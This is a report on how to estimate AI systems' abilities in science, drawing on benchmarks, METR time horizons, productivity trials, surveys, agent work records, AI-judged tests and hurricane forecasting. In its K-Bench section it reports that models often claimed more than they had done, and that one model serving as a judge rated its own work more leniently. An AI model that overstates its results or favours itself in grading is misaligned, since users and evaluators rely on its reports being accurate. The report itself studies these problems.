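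Errors of this kind limit the highest score a system can legitimately reach on a saturated benchmark. Epoch AI estimates that 5% to 10% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified are flawed, so a trend extended toward 100% will eventually predict scores above that limit. A flawed answer key can also make a benchmark seem harder than it is. Chandra and colleagues' agents did better on a new set of physics problems than agents had on some other physics benchmarks, even though the new problems looked more advanced on average than those in existing collections. The researchers suggest that inaccurate marking on the other benchmarks may partly explain this. If so, some of the apparent room for improvement on those benchmarks does not exist.

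Astra's score of 49 out of 50 also needs a margin of error. Chandra and colleagues ran each agent only once, and with 50 problems the 95% interval runs from about 90% to almost 100%. Some problems were linked, so an error in one could lead to errors in others. The open-weight model GLM 5.3 scored 26 without web access and 21 with it, but this isn't good evidence that it works better offline, because the gap came largely from an early sign error it made in a linked set of problems when it had web access.

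The result supports the narrow but impressive claim that an AI agent can do well-defined calculations from current theoretical physics, without hints, for less than $3 each on average. A world expert would typically need a day or less for each, and a physicist from a neighbouring specialty much longer. Choosing a problem and turning it into a calculation are separate rows of the task list. In Chandra and colleagues' experience, agents lack physicists' taste in problems and are poor at switching to an easier but equally interesting problem when the original is too hard. They acknowledge that they have not measured this and that other researchers' experiences may differ.

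### One success and consistent success

A headline score usually counts one attempt per question, but a laboratory that uses a system every day needs it to succeed every time. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measures the difference between succeeding once and succeeding every time on 544 questions that most people can answer, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families of four close variants, and the Google team keeps 432 questions private to limit leaks.

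Each model answered every question six times. If c of the six answers are correct, the chance that four answers drawn at random are all correct is

C(c, 4) / C(6, 4)

where C(c, 4) is the number of ways to choose four of the correct answers. A model that is right five times out of six scores 83% by the usual measure. If the test asks only for at least one success in four draws, it scores 100%. If all four must be right, it scores 5/15, or 33%. To get a score for the whole family, Kelly and colleagues multiply the results for its four variants, which gives the chance that all 16 answers are correct.

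The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. On the strict measure they averaged 85.8%, with scores from 80.5% to 92.4%. Across all 18 models, the gap between the share of families solved at least once and the share solved every time ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

The strict score is higher than it would be if errors were random. A model with an independent 97% chance of answering correctly on each try would get 16 in a row right only 61% of the time. The best models did much better because their errors clustered on particular questions. Across all the models, visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers. This is useful for an estimate because a biologist can work around a weakness in reading images more easily than errors that might turn up anywhere.

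Kelly and colleagues chose questions that at least one model had already failed, so the error rates are probably higher than they would be on easy, everyday questions. In the final set, a single person answered the original question in each family correctly 90.8% of the time, which is below the best models' single-try scores. The study did not test the same people repeatedly, so it does not show whether humans are more consistent. The results show that "97% accurate" is an incomplete description, and an estimate should specify whether the figure refers to one attempt or to a run of them.

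### Time horizons

Percentages from different benchmarks are hard to compare. METR instead expresses ability as a time horizon, the length of task, in skilled human time, that a system completes half the time. *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* explains the calculation. Researchers record how long skilled people take on a range of tasks, then estimate how an AI system's chance of success falls as tasks get longer, and read off the length at which that chance is 50%. The underlying curve is again logistic, with the logarithm of task length in place of the date:

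ln(p / (1 − p)) = b(ln H − ln L)

Here p is the chance of success, L is the length of the task, H is the time horizon, and b is how sharply success falls with length. When L equals H, the right-hand side is 0 and the chance is one half.

A system with a 27-hour horizon will fail half of the tasks that take a person 27 hours. The figure does not measure how long the system itself works. METR also reports horizons for 80% success, which are shorter and usually more relevant to work that nobody will check closely.

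METR used to estimate that time horizons doubled every seven months, according to *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on an update to the figures. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues) put the doubling time at about 3.6 months, or roughly tenfold growth a year. Public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours on METR's new, harder tasks with checkable answers. Another year at that pace would give about 270 hours, or nearly seven 40-hour weeks.

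The tasks mainly involve software, and progress on them may not carry over to work that is harder to judge. METR's update also included some harder-to-judge tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article, describes two of them. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A biologist who wants to know how well AI can plan experiments should probably give these two results more weight than the 27-hour figure.

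#### Why the estimates widen

Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives an example of a system outgrowing its test. METR, where Cotra works, estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The top of that interval is more than 12 times the bottom, which is about 13 months of progress at a doubling time of 3.6 months.

The horizon is the task length at which the system's success rate falls to 50%, so estimating it requires enough tasks that the system fails. METR had only 19 software tasks that it estimated would take people longer than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time, and four of them reliably. With so few failures among the longest tasks, many curves fit the results, including some that don't fall to 50% until far beyond the length of most of the tasks. The interval therefore extends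 much further above 12 hours than below it. METR had also guessed how long many of the long tasks would take people instead of measuring it.

More runs of the same tasks would help only a little. METR needed longer tasks, since most of those behind the original calculation took people eight hours or less, as METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) acknowledges. METR's first revision added some longer tasks, and the November update added much longer ones. The longer tasks restore precision but create a break in the series, because a change in horizon between the old and new sets may partly reflect the change of tasks. Forecasters should check how the same model does on both sets before joining the two series.

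#### How far to trust the trend

The growth rate seems more robust than any single horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous re-analysis on the forum LessWrong, allowed for uncertainty in how long people take on each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons were less stable. Counting people's failed attempts raised them by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error that affects all tasks equally shifts every model's horizon together and doesn't change the growth rate. However, the doubling time could also be wrong if METR had recruited stronger people for the harder tasks, and ErnestScribbler did not have the data to test this.

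Some doublings of the time horizon can also be harder than others, even when the doubling time is constant. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming a straight-line relation between difficulty and the logarithm of human time. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for AI. Going from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This may explain part of the rapid growth in early horizons. Outside the 2-to-30-minute range, the usual straight-line assumption held fairly well.

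Human time may stop being a good measure of difficulty for very long tasks. Cotra points out that several people cannot usefully share an hour of debugging, but they can often split up a month-long software project. An AI system that can do each part and keep good records might complete the project without any special ability to work for a month. She doubts that this would work fully, because people on long projects benefit from understanding the whole. A colleague of hers has proposed instead measuring difficulty by the time a large team would need.

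The remaining doubt is whether tidy test tasks resemble real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons for 80% success with figures that OpenAI and Google published about their internal work. Estimates based on METR's chart were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. These estimates were extrapolated from a general index of AI ability, not measured by METR on the same models, so some of the gap may come from the extrapolation. Even so, a gap this large is a strong reason not to treat a benchmark horizon as the length of job that a company can hand over to AI.

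### Benchmarks that still separate the best systems

Once the best systems all score near the top of a benchmark, it is hard to tell from new scores which is better or how fast they are improving. For example, on *Physics* (2025), a benchmark of university-level problems, GPT-6 Astra scored 90.4% and the open-weight DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 88.2%. On TheoPhysEval, with web search, the same two models scored 98% and 54%. Someone who looked only at the university problems would conclude that DeepSeek, the cheaper model, was nearly as good as GPT-6 Astra for research calculations.

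*PHYRD* (2026) tests whether systems can reproduce and extend published work in theoretical physics. It also shows a wide spread of scores, but among slightly older models. On 26 of its problems, GPT-5.6 Sol answered 127 of 139 sub-questions correctly, and two other models each got about two thirds right. Because an older model already scores above 90%, this part of the benchmark may soon stop separating the newest systems.

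| Benchmark | Best score | Others for comparison | Does it separate the best? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Physics* | GPT-6 Astra, 90.4% | GPT-6 Sol, 90.0%; DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, 88.2% | No |
| TheoPhysEval, with web search | GPT-6 Astra, 98% | Claude Opus 5.5, 92%; DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, 54% | Barely, though it separates them from weaker systems |
| *PHYRD*, 26 problems | GPT-5.6 Sol, 91% | DeepSeek v4 Pro, 83%; Qwen3.7-Max, 67% | It separated older models; little room is left |
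| Humanity's First Exam, one try | 98% | 96% for the lowest of the top five | No |
| Humanity's First Exam, all 16 tries | 92.4% | 80.5% for the lowest of the top five | Yes |

The three-problem difference between Astra and Opus on TheoPhysEval is within the noise of a single run, and the two tied at 46 without web search. The 50 problems cost about $116 with Astra and $240 with Opus, so a physicist choosing between them may find price a more useful comparison than score.

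The last two rows for Humanity's First Exam use the same questions, but requiring consistent success widens the spread among the top five from about 2 points to 12. Although the exam is not a science benchmark, a nearly saturated biology benchmark could adopt the same rule to separate top scores without any new questions.

Other benchmarks, including FrontierScience and CritPt, mix research-level problems with simpler ones, according to Chandra and colleagues. The overall score on a mixed test can rise because systems have solved the remaining easy questions, so a forecaster should plot the research-level part separately if its scores are available. Terminal-Bench-Science covers more fields, so it could be used for estimates outside physics.

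Harder calculations would help physics benchmarks distinguish between systems again, but they would still leave out the earlier stages of research. *FrontierPhysics* (2026) evaluates agents on physics research from end to end, so it comes closer to covering the research tasks that TheoPhysEval omits. Such work is harder to mark because a question may have several good approaches and no single numerical answer. As systems master the tasks that a program can mark, the benchmarks that still distinguish between them will increasingly rely on specialists to judge the results.

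## Gathering evidence from real use

When a task has no good benchmark, an estimate has to rely on what happens when people use AI in their own work. This evidence comes from controlled trials, surveys, work records, tests made from users' requests, and operational results such as published weather forecasts.

| Kind of evidence | What it can show | Usual bias | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled trial | Whether AI changes the time or output of comparable work | People who rely on AI stay away; the tasks may be untypical | Months to years |
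| Survey | Who uses AI, what for, and how much they think it helps | People misjudge how long the work would have taken; enthusiasts are more likely to answer | Months |
| Work records | What people hand over, and how often they have to step in | Users choose the tasks; the seller of the system often does the counting | Weeks |
| Tests from real requests | How systems cope with vague requests and messy files | Results depend on the judges; nobody answers the system's questions | Weeks to months |
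| Operational results | Accuracy in the actual job, next to the existing method | Few fields have them; accuracy may not bring benefits | Days |

The delay matters a great deal at the current pace of progress. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, as Kinniment and colleagues found, a trial that takes a year to run and publish will describe systems with time horizons about a tenth as long as those of the systems its readers use.

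### Trials with programmers

Most trials relevant to research involve programmers, although one tested AI help for novices in a biology laboratory. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui and colleagues, 2025) pools experiments on 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company. Each company gave a random group of developers an assistant that suggests code as they type. Developers who used it completed 26% more tasks, with a 95% interval from about 6% to 46%. Less experienced developers gained more.

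Cui and colleagues counted pull requests, which are sets of changes that a developer submits for review. This count can rise without any more work getting done, because a developer can split one change into two. Becker, Rush and colleagues avoided this problem in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025) by fixing the tasks in advance. Their trial for METR had 16 developers, who had worked on their projects for five years on average. Each developer listed real tasks and forecast how long they would take, and each task was then randomly assigned to be done with AI allowed or not allowed. The 246 tasks took about two hours each. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

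Tasks took 19% longer with AI (95% interval: 2% to 39%). The raw difference was 34%, but the tasks that allowed AI happened to be slightly harder, and the analysis corrected for that. Screen recordings showed that developers with AI spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it prompting, waiting, reviewing and doing nothing visible. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions.

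Becker and colleagues think the setting explains part of the slowdown. The projects averaged more than a million lines of code, and the developers had knowledge of the projects that wasn't available to the AI. Someone starting a small project, or working in unfamiliar code, might have gained a lot from using AI. A biologist who writes a short script for a new dataset is probably closer to that situation than to the trial.

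#### The follow-up

METR's second experiment, which started in August 2025, covered more than 800 tasks by ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. AI now cut the time tasks took by an estimated 18% for the original developers (confidence interval from 38% less time to 9% more) and by 4% for the new ones (15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero, so AI may have had no effect on either group's speed.

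METR writes the first of these results as a "speedup" of −18%, which is easy to misread as a slowdown. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI programming, describes the original group's result as essentially unchanged, although it had gone from 19% slower to 18% faster. Anyone comparing such figures should first convert them all to time with AI divided by time without AI.

METR lost developers who refused to work without AI, and those who took part submitted a skewed selection of tasks. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One avoided any task that would take two hours with AI and twenty without. Another finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. Some developers also ran an AI agent on one task while working on another, so they could not say how long either had taken.

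The missing developers and tasks are probably the ones with the largest gains, so METR regards its figures as a likely lower bound. An outside re-analysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), found a speed-up of 6% across the whole sample and between 5% and 25% in different contexts. An estimate using values deliberately chosen to favour AI reached 20%, but no re-analysis can recover data on tasks that developers never submitted.

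METR is considering several other designs. Randomly assigning each developer to use AI for everything or for nothing would stop them from picking tasks, but even fewer AI enthusiasts would agree to take part. Fixed tasks would make comparison easier but bring back the artificiality that the first trial avoided. Shorter, better-paid experiments seem the most promising, as long as some developers are still willing to give up AI for a few days.

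### Testing the 10% to 20% figure

Epoch AI predicts that AI assistants will eventually raise productivity in many sciences by 10% to 20% "within tasks". It bases this figure on evidence from software development. From the literature review and trial by Becker and colleagues, Epoch AI counted seven studies, of which six found speed-ups or increases in output of 20% to 70% and one found a 20% slowdown. It considered the slowdown study perhaps the most thorough of the seven and took a 20% gain as its starting point for the tools of 2025. Epoch AI accepts that the work of a mathematician or theoretical biologist may be harder to automate than a programmer's. This presumably explains the lower figure of 10%, although Epoch AI gives no calculation.

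The review does not quite match that count. It lists three experiments on artificial tasks, which found speed-ups of 56% and 21% and a 65% rise in how often developers met a task's requirements. The three studies of real work found increases of 14% to 51%, so at least one result was below 20%. The six positive results also share weaknesses. The artificial tasks included building a very basic web server, and a model's training data probably contained many examples of that. The studies of real work counted lines of code, saved changes or pull requests, all of which can increase without any gain in productivity.

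The percentages also measure different things. Becker and colleagues use "speed-up" to mean a reduction in time, and a 56% reduction lets a developer finish 127% more tasks per hour (1 / 0.44 = 2.27). A 21% reduction lets a developer finish 27% more, while taking 19% longer per task means finishing 16% fewer. Putting all the results on the same scale would show a wider spread than Epoch AI's range suggests.

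But if the six positive results average 45%, the middle of Epoch AI's range, a simple average with the 20% slowdown would be about 36%. Bringing that down to 20% would mean giving the slowdown study about 38% of the total weight, instead of the 14% it has as one study in seven. Extra weight is reasonable because the study's tasks were real and fixed in advance, but it had only 16 developers in an unusual setting. An estimate of 20% is sensible, though another careful reader could have chosen 10% or 35%.

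Applying the figure to other sciences requires a further assumption. Epoch AI found no systematic study of productivity among mathematicians, only their own accounts of using AI. The figure also describes gains "within tasks", so overall output may rise by less. If AI makes a biologist 20% more productive at desk work, and desk work takes half her time, the same work takes 0.5 + 0.5/1.2, or about 92% of the time it did before. Her overall output could rise by about 9%. With a 10% gain at the desk, it could rise by about 5%.

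The largest problem with the 20% figure is that it describes assistants from 2025 and earlier. Epoch AI applies it to a future in which other scientists have comparable assistants, but the systems scientists will have in 2030 are likely to be much better. It would be safer to say that an assistant like the ones programmers had in 2025 probably raises output on suitable desk tasks by 10% to 20%, that gains from zero to 50% would be unsurprising, and that the estimate does not cover agents that do whole tasks alone.

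### Surveys of scientists

Surveys can cover fields that have no trials. In *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 637 scientists for Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech. They reported that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average, and that they spent most of that time on research. Nearly half used AI every day. They used specialised models, such as those that predict protein structures, about as much as coding assistants, so a survey that asked only about chatbots would have missed much of their AI use.

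In a 40-hour week, saving seven hours would mean doing 47 hours' worth of work, a gain of 17.5%. This falls within Epoch AI's range but doesn't independently confirm it. Epoch AI's figure applies only to the tasks that AI helps with, while the seven hours are a self-reported saving across the whole week. Hall points out in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that the scientists came from online panels, which may have included too many frequent AI users. Google also sells the kind of product that the survey asked about.

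Scientists spend some of the saved time checking the AI's output. Codreanu told Hall that, among those who save time with AI, 89% spend more than a tenth of that time on checking, and 46% spend more than a quarter. If the seven hours don't already exclude checking time, a scientist who spends a quarter of them on checks saves about five and a quarter hours.

#### Why reported and measured time differ

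The METR trial is the best evidence on how well people judge the time AI saves them, because it recorded both their estimates and their actual times. Developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and after the study they believed it had cut it by 20%. In fact, a task that would have taken an hour without AI took them 71 minutes with it on average, though they thought it had taken 48. Experts in economics and machine learning did no better, forecasting cuts of 39% and 38%, respectively.

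The developers' forecasts for individual tasks correlated fairly well with the actual times (0.64 with AI and 0.59 without). They knew which tasks were long, but they misjudged how AI changed the time they took. To report time saved, a person has to guess how long the same task would have taken without AI. Some developers found work with AI less tiring, which may have made it seem shorter. It is also easy to remember the moment when fifty lines of code appeared and forget the minutes spent waiting for them and cleaning them up.

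AI also changes which tasks people do. In a survey published in May (METR, 2026), the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but estimated that their work was only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. A scientist might make a figure in ten minutes instead of thirty and correctly report that AI tripled her speed. But if she would not have made the figure by hand, she has not saved twenty minutes, and the figure may not be worth much.

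Respondents to the same survey estimated that in March 2025, when the first trial was finding a slowdown, AI was already making their work 1.3 times as valuable. The survey and the trial covered different people doing different work, so both results could be right. METR's staff reported the smallest gains of any group, and METR suspects this is because they remember the trial. The size of the error probably varies with the tool and the work, so the trial's 39 points should not be subtracted from every survey. The seven hours are better evidence that scientists find AI useful than of how much more research they do.

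#### The growing backlog

About 41% of the scientists told Codreanu and colleagues that their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. According to Hall, about 44% said their main bottleneck had moved over the past two years to later stages of research, such as physical experiments and data collection. These answers are probably more reliable than the hours, because the scientists have seen both of the situations they are comparing. But a backlog can also grow because a grant ended or AI makes it easy to come up with weak ideas.

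If experiments have become the bottleneck, an hour saved at the desk may add little to a laboratory's results. Suppose AI lets a group propose twenty hypotheses a month instead of ten, but its equipment can test only eight. The group gains only if it can pick a better eight from twenty than from ten, so an estimate for biology should account for whether AI can both generate and rank hypotheses.

### Records of delegated work

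Work records don't depend on anyone's memory. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed more than half a million messages from 1,819 academic scientists on a ChatGPT plan for researchers. Reading and writing accounted for over half of the average scientist's scientific messages. After about a third of their requests, the scientists followed up to have something clarified, checked or revised, and they did so more often when the request needed more expertise.

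Such records show what people ask for much better than whether they got it. A scientist who doesn't follow up may be satisfied or may have given up. Light use of AI for a task may reflect a confidentiality rule or a lack of interest rather than a weakness of the AI. Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026), based on 207,000 research sessions, therefore examines how use relates to capability instead of equating the two.

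OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) provides something closer to a success rate. Its November edition covers the research tasks that OpenAI staff hand over to coding agents. The table shows the estimated share of these tasks that agents completed without human help, as reported in EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
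|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

The logistic formula for time horizons gives a rough comparison with benchmarks. If we take 2.8 and 5.7 hours as the logarithmic midpoints of the two bands, the October figures imply a 50% horizon of about 2.2 hours. The March figures imply about 50 minutes, although that extrapolates below the shortest band. The horizon would then have doubled about every five months, which is slower than METR's 3.6 months but still very fast. The level is far below the 27 hours that public models reached on METR's test tasks. Part of the difference is that OpenAI's figures count only unaided work, so they exclude tasks where an agent needed one hint from a researcher but may still have saved her several hours.

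#### Success by type of work

Agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of tasks that involved writing code to run finished models and serve them to users. A single average would be a poor guide to either job, and it can also change with the mix of tasks. If agents did only these two kinds of work, and monitoring grew from 20% to 50% of the tasks, the average success rate would rise from 36% to 52% without any improvement in the agents.

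Something like this may have happened to a lesser degree. The Rundown AI noted that in OpenAI's previous figures, monitoring and troubleshooting had grown as a share of the agents' work. But as agents improve, researchers may also trust them with harder problems, which would hide some of the improvement. To separate the two effects, OpenAI would have to report success over time for each type and length of work, or give new agents a fixed set of old tasks.

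#### OpenAI's stake

OpenAI sells coding agents, so it benefits if people believe these agents can do research. It also has a public target to meet. In the September edition of *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI announced that by its own measurements it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern" and was making strong progress towards an automated AI researcher by March 2028. OpenAI chooses the measures and estimates both how long a person would have needed and whether the agent succeeded, and outsiders cannot inspect the tasks.

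Small choices about which tasks to count can change the result. According to The Rundown AI, the September charts left out tasks with an uncertain outcome. If the October figures also left them out, and there were 25 uncertain tasks for every 100 clear ones, counting all the uncertain tasks as failures would lower the 46% to 37%. The September report also showed a record number of experiments per researcher in August, but the researchers had more computing power too, and there was no comparison group.

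The figures deserve some weight. OpenAI could have left out the 25% if it only wanted publicity, and it cautions that research as a whole will probably not speed up as much as these measures suggest. Its heavy use of its own agents also suggests that they help. The median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices, and *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) puts the heaviest use at $23,000. List prices overstate what this costs OpenAI, because it runs its own models.

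The gap between 79% and 25% is probably more trustworthy than either figure, because a general tendency to count generously would raise both. A forecaster estimating what AI can do in AI research could reasonably conclude that agents can usually watch over a training run alone but usually cannot write serving code alone. To trust the exact percentages, the forecaster would want outsiders to judge a random sample of the tasks.

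Even accurate records of one person's work can miss problems the work causes for others. *Vibe Coding* describes data from the company Faros AI on 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams. The individual gains persisted up to May 2026, but code review time, bugs per developer and incidents per change all grew several times faster than the gains. The equivalent in a laboratory would be a student who produces twice as many analyses while her supervisor spends extra time finding the errors in them.

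### Real requests turned into tests

Work records show how well one group of users did with the systems they used. In *K-Bench*, Brueckner, Patel and colleagues (2026) compared systems by giving nine models the same real requests. The researchers work for K-Dense, which runs an AI agent for scientists. They drew 200 user sessions at random and kept the 178 that no model refused. Each model received only the user's first message, word for word, with any attached files. About 70% of the requests came with files, and many left part of the goal unstated.

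Such requests have no answer key, so three AI judges opened the files each run had produced and scored the work from 0 to 10 without being told which model had done it. A score of 8 meant a scientist in the field would accept the work with minor edits. GPT-5.6 Sol had the best average, 8.04, with an interval from 7.80 to 8.23. All three judges considered 19% of the 1,602 runs fully successful, and all three rejected 46%.

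The pattern of errors is more useful than the ranking. Every model scored higher for communication (7.33 on average) than for scientific accuracy (6.22). The judges' most common complaint was that a model claimed more than it had done or found, which they noted in 31% of assessments. Nearly half of the runs produced no file, though some requests needed only a written answer. A scientist who judges an AI system by how well its report reads will therefore overrate it, which is another reason to be wary of survey answers.

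The judges ranked the models in nearly the same order but disagreed on how good the work was. The strictest judge rated 22% of runs fully successful and the most lenient 49%. The strictest was GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the nine contestants, and it scored its own work noticeably more leniently. The other two judges both ranked Claude Opus 5 first. No human scored any of the runs, so nobody knows whether scientists would have agreed with the strict judge or the lenient one. K-Bench is therefore much better evidence for statements such as "accuracy lags behind presentation" than for "AI completes 40% of scientific requests", even though 40% is the share of runs that a majority of the judges passed.

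The test was also harder than normal use in one respect, because the models could not ask questions or receive corrections. They also lacked the scientific databases and special instructions that K-Dense gives its own agent. K-Dense has a commercial interest in the result, since weak scores for the bare models make its additions look more valuable, though Brueckner and colleagues do not claim to have measured the difference those additions make.

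Reusing real requests keeps the delay short. Brueckner and colleagues ran all nine models within a week in August 2026, for about $3,650, and could repeat the test on newer models at a similar cost. By December, OpenAI and Anthropic had released stronger models, so the scores were out of date. The requests belong to users and remain private, so only K-Dense can rerun them.

### Weather prediction

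Forecasters can check a forecast against the weather that followed, so they don't need a panel of judges. Conventional forecasts come from numerical models, which calculate the physics of the atmosphere step by step on supercomputers. AI models instead learn patterns from decades of past weather.

Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that AI already matched or beat the best numerical weather forecasts from hours to tens of days ahead. It expected further gains by 2030, especially for rare events such as hurricanes, and thought better data would matter most. Comparisons with past weather supported the claim about current performance, showing that AI methods were up to 10% to 30% more accurate for temperature, pressure, wind, rain and snow. They also used less computing power. GenCast, a Google DeepMind model, produced a forecast in eight minutes on a single chip, while the leading numerical methods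 needed hours on a supercomputer.

The evidence on hurricanes was thinner, consisting mainly of what researchers expected. One told Epoch AI, "I've learned not to bet against ML [machine learning]". Global averages are a poor measure of hurricane forecasts, because most places have no hurricane on most days. When testing on past weather, developers can also adjust a model until it does well on storms whose paths they already know.

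Epoch AI described AI as an addition to numerical weather models, not a full replacement, because the historical records used to train AI depend on those models. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (Stanford HAI, 2026) reports that in 2025 a system called Aardvark Weather replaced the whole numerical process for producing a forecast. This weakens Epoch AI's point but doesn't refute it, because an AI system that makes forecasts without a numerical model may still have learned from records that numerical models helped create.

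#### The 2026 hurricane season

The US National Hurricane Center has used AI models since June 2025. Google DeepMind published its hurricane model in *Nature* in August 2026. According to AFP's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026), the model's three-day forecasts are on average as good as the two-day forecasts of earlier models, and the center ranks the model among its best tools. The extra day is easy to interpret because a city can use it to evacuate.

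The harder test is to compare DeepMind's model with the center's official forecasts, which experienced forecasters write after looking at many models. Michael Lowry did this for the season up to 6 September in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (2026). The model predicted the storms' paths better than the official forecasts did, by up to 30% at five days, and predicted their strength about as well.

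The error in a path forecast is the distance between the storm's forecast centre and its actual centre. If the official five-day forecasts missed by 200 miles on average, an error 30% smaller would be 140 miles. The official forecasters could see the AI model's output, so the comparison was between the model and people who had access to it. The result suggests that they would have predicted paths more accurately by relying on the model more, at least in those months.

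The season was only about half over by then, and 30% was the largest gap at any range. A season also has few storms, so one unusual storm could change the average considerably. Successive forecasts for the same storm tend to be wrong in the same direction, so a hundred forecasts provide far less evidence than a hundred independent tests. Even so, the 2025 estimate that AI would get better at forecasting hurricanes appears to have come true for storm paths within a year. For strength, the evidence supports only the claim that AI has caught up with the official forecasts.

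#### Why daily verification is so strong

Operational weather results are the most trustworthy evidence in this section. Forecasters publish each forecast before anyone knows the outcome, so the answer cannot have leaked into the training data. A few days later, they can compare the forecast with measurements of the actual weather, without relying on the developer's judgment or an AI judge. Google has as much of a stake in its hurricane model as OpenAI has in its agents, but that matters much less when anyone can compare a storm's published path with its real one. The AI model and the existing method are also tested on the same storms, so an easy season doesn't favour either of them.

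Epoch AI rated weather forecasts as not easily checkable at the time of use. An official deciding today whether to evacuate cannot check a five-day forecast first, but she can look up how often the same model's forecasts have been right. A long public record partly makes up for the lack of an immediate check.

A more accurate forecast of a hurricane's path helps only if officials act on it and people leave in time, and measuring that benefit takes years. The potential value is large. Epoch AI cites an estimate that better hurricane forecasts saved the United States $70 billion between 2007 and 2020.

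Few sciences receive results every day, but many could copy part of the method. Researchers who predict protein structures have long done so in the CASP competitions, where teams submit predictions before the organisers release the measured structures. A biology laboratory could have an AI system and its own scientists predict the outcome of each planned experiment, and store the predictions with a date. With two experiments a week, it would have about a hundred scored predictions from the AI system after a year, all on its own problems, and could compare them with its scientists' predictions.

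## Asking experts in the field

For tasks with neither a benchmark nor a record of use, an estimate has to rely mostly on the people who do the work. Their testimony also helps with tasks that have benchmark scores, because someone has to judge what a given score would change in a laboratory.

### Whom to ask

A good expert to interview knows the work and has recently used the best AI systems to do it. Many people meet only one of these conditions. A professor who last analysed her own data ten years ago may know which questions matter, but not how long it now takes to clean a dataset. A developer at an AI company may know the newest model well, but never have lost a month of work to a contaminated sample. It is usually easier to interview several people who know different things than to find one person who meets both conditions.

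The interviewer should record each person's knowledge, use of AI and stake next to their answers. Here are two invented records for an estimate about biology:

| | Expert A | Expert B |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the work | Heads a cell biology laboratory; last worked at the bench in 2019 | Postdoctoral researcher; at the bench three days a week |
| Use of AI | A free chatbot, a few times, in early 2025 | A leading paid agent, last week, on her own data |
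| Stake | Owns shares in an AI drug company | Her next job may depend on skills that AI is learning |

Neither A's shares nor B's career is a reason to exclude them as experts. A can explain how laboratories choose their projects, but his opinion of AI's data analysis is about a system that is long out of date. B can say what an agent did with her data last week. A's stake might make him too optimistic and B's might make her too pessimistic, but the reverse is just as possible. A stake matters least when the expert reports something that others can check.

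### Four different questions

"Will AI transform your field?" combines several questions. An interviewer will learn more by asking four questions separately: what the work consists of, what AI has done for the expert so far, what would change if a system solved a particular benchmark, and what will happen and by when.

Experts answer the first question from daily observation, and a colleague can confirm or correct what they say. They also answer the second from direct experience, but the interviewer should ask what happened instead of how many hours AI saved. The programmers in METR's 2025 trial believed that AI had made them faster when it had made them slower. They would probably have been more reliable about what they gave the AI, what it produced and how much of that they kept.

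The third question is hypothetical, but it doesn't require the expert to predict AI progress. A biologist told to assume that a system can find the faulty step in a protocol nine times in ten only has to work out how that would change her work. The assumption has to be precise. One researcher whom Owen interviewed pointed out that an AI system might carry out a "well-defined" experiment because its training data contained similar examples, or because someone had given it the same documentation that a human would get. An ability that depended on similar examples would be much less useful for new research.

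The last question requires a view on future AI models, their price, regulation, and how quickly colleagues will change their habits. Expertise in a scientific field helps little with most of these, and an expert may not learn for years that a forecast was wrong. Owen cites a survey of AI researchers in which forecasts of when AI could do all of their own tasks ranged from years to centuries. The results also changed with the wording of the question, which is a reason to trust such forecasts less than an expert's description of last week's work.

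### Interviews with eight AI researchers

Owen interviewed eight researchers and engineers for an hour each in a 2024 study funded by the UK AI Safety Institute. He found them through their publications, existing professional contacts and referrals. All had published at leading machine-learning conferences or had similar experience. Four had worked on large language models at leading companies or on prominent open-source models, and the others studied subjects such as new model designs and how models work internally.

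The interviewer first asked participants to describe their work. Most said that choosing what to study was extremely important, but they seemed to spend little dedicated time on it. Engineering and debugging took up much more. An AI system could therefore do the work that fills half of a researcher's hours without making any of the decisions that matter most to a project. Participants also described work that published papers rarely mention. One kept a spreadsheet to organise training jobs on a shared computer cluster, and another said that much of their work was dealing with problems in such clusters.

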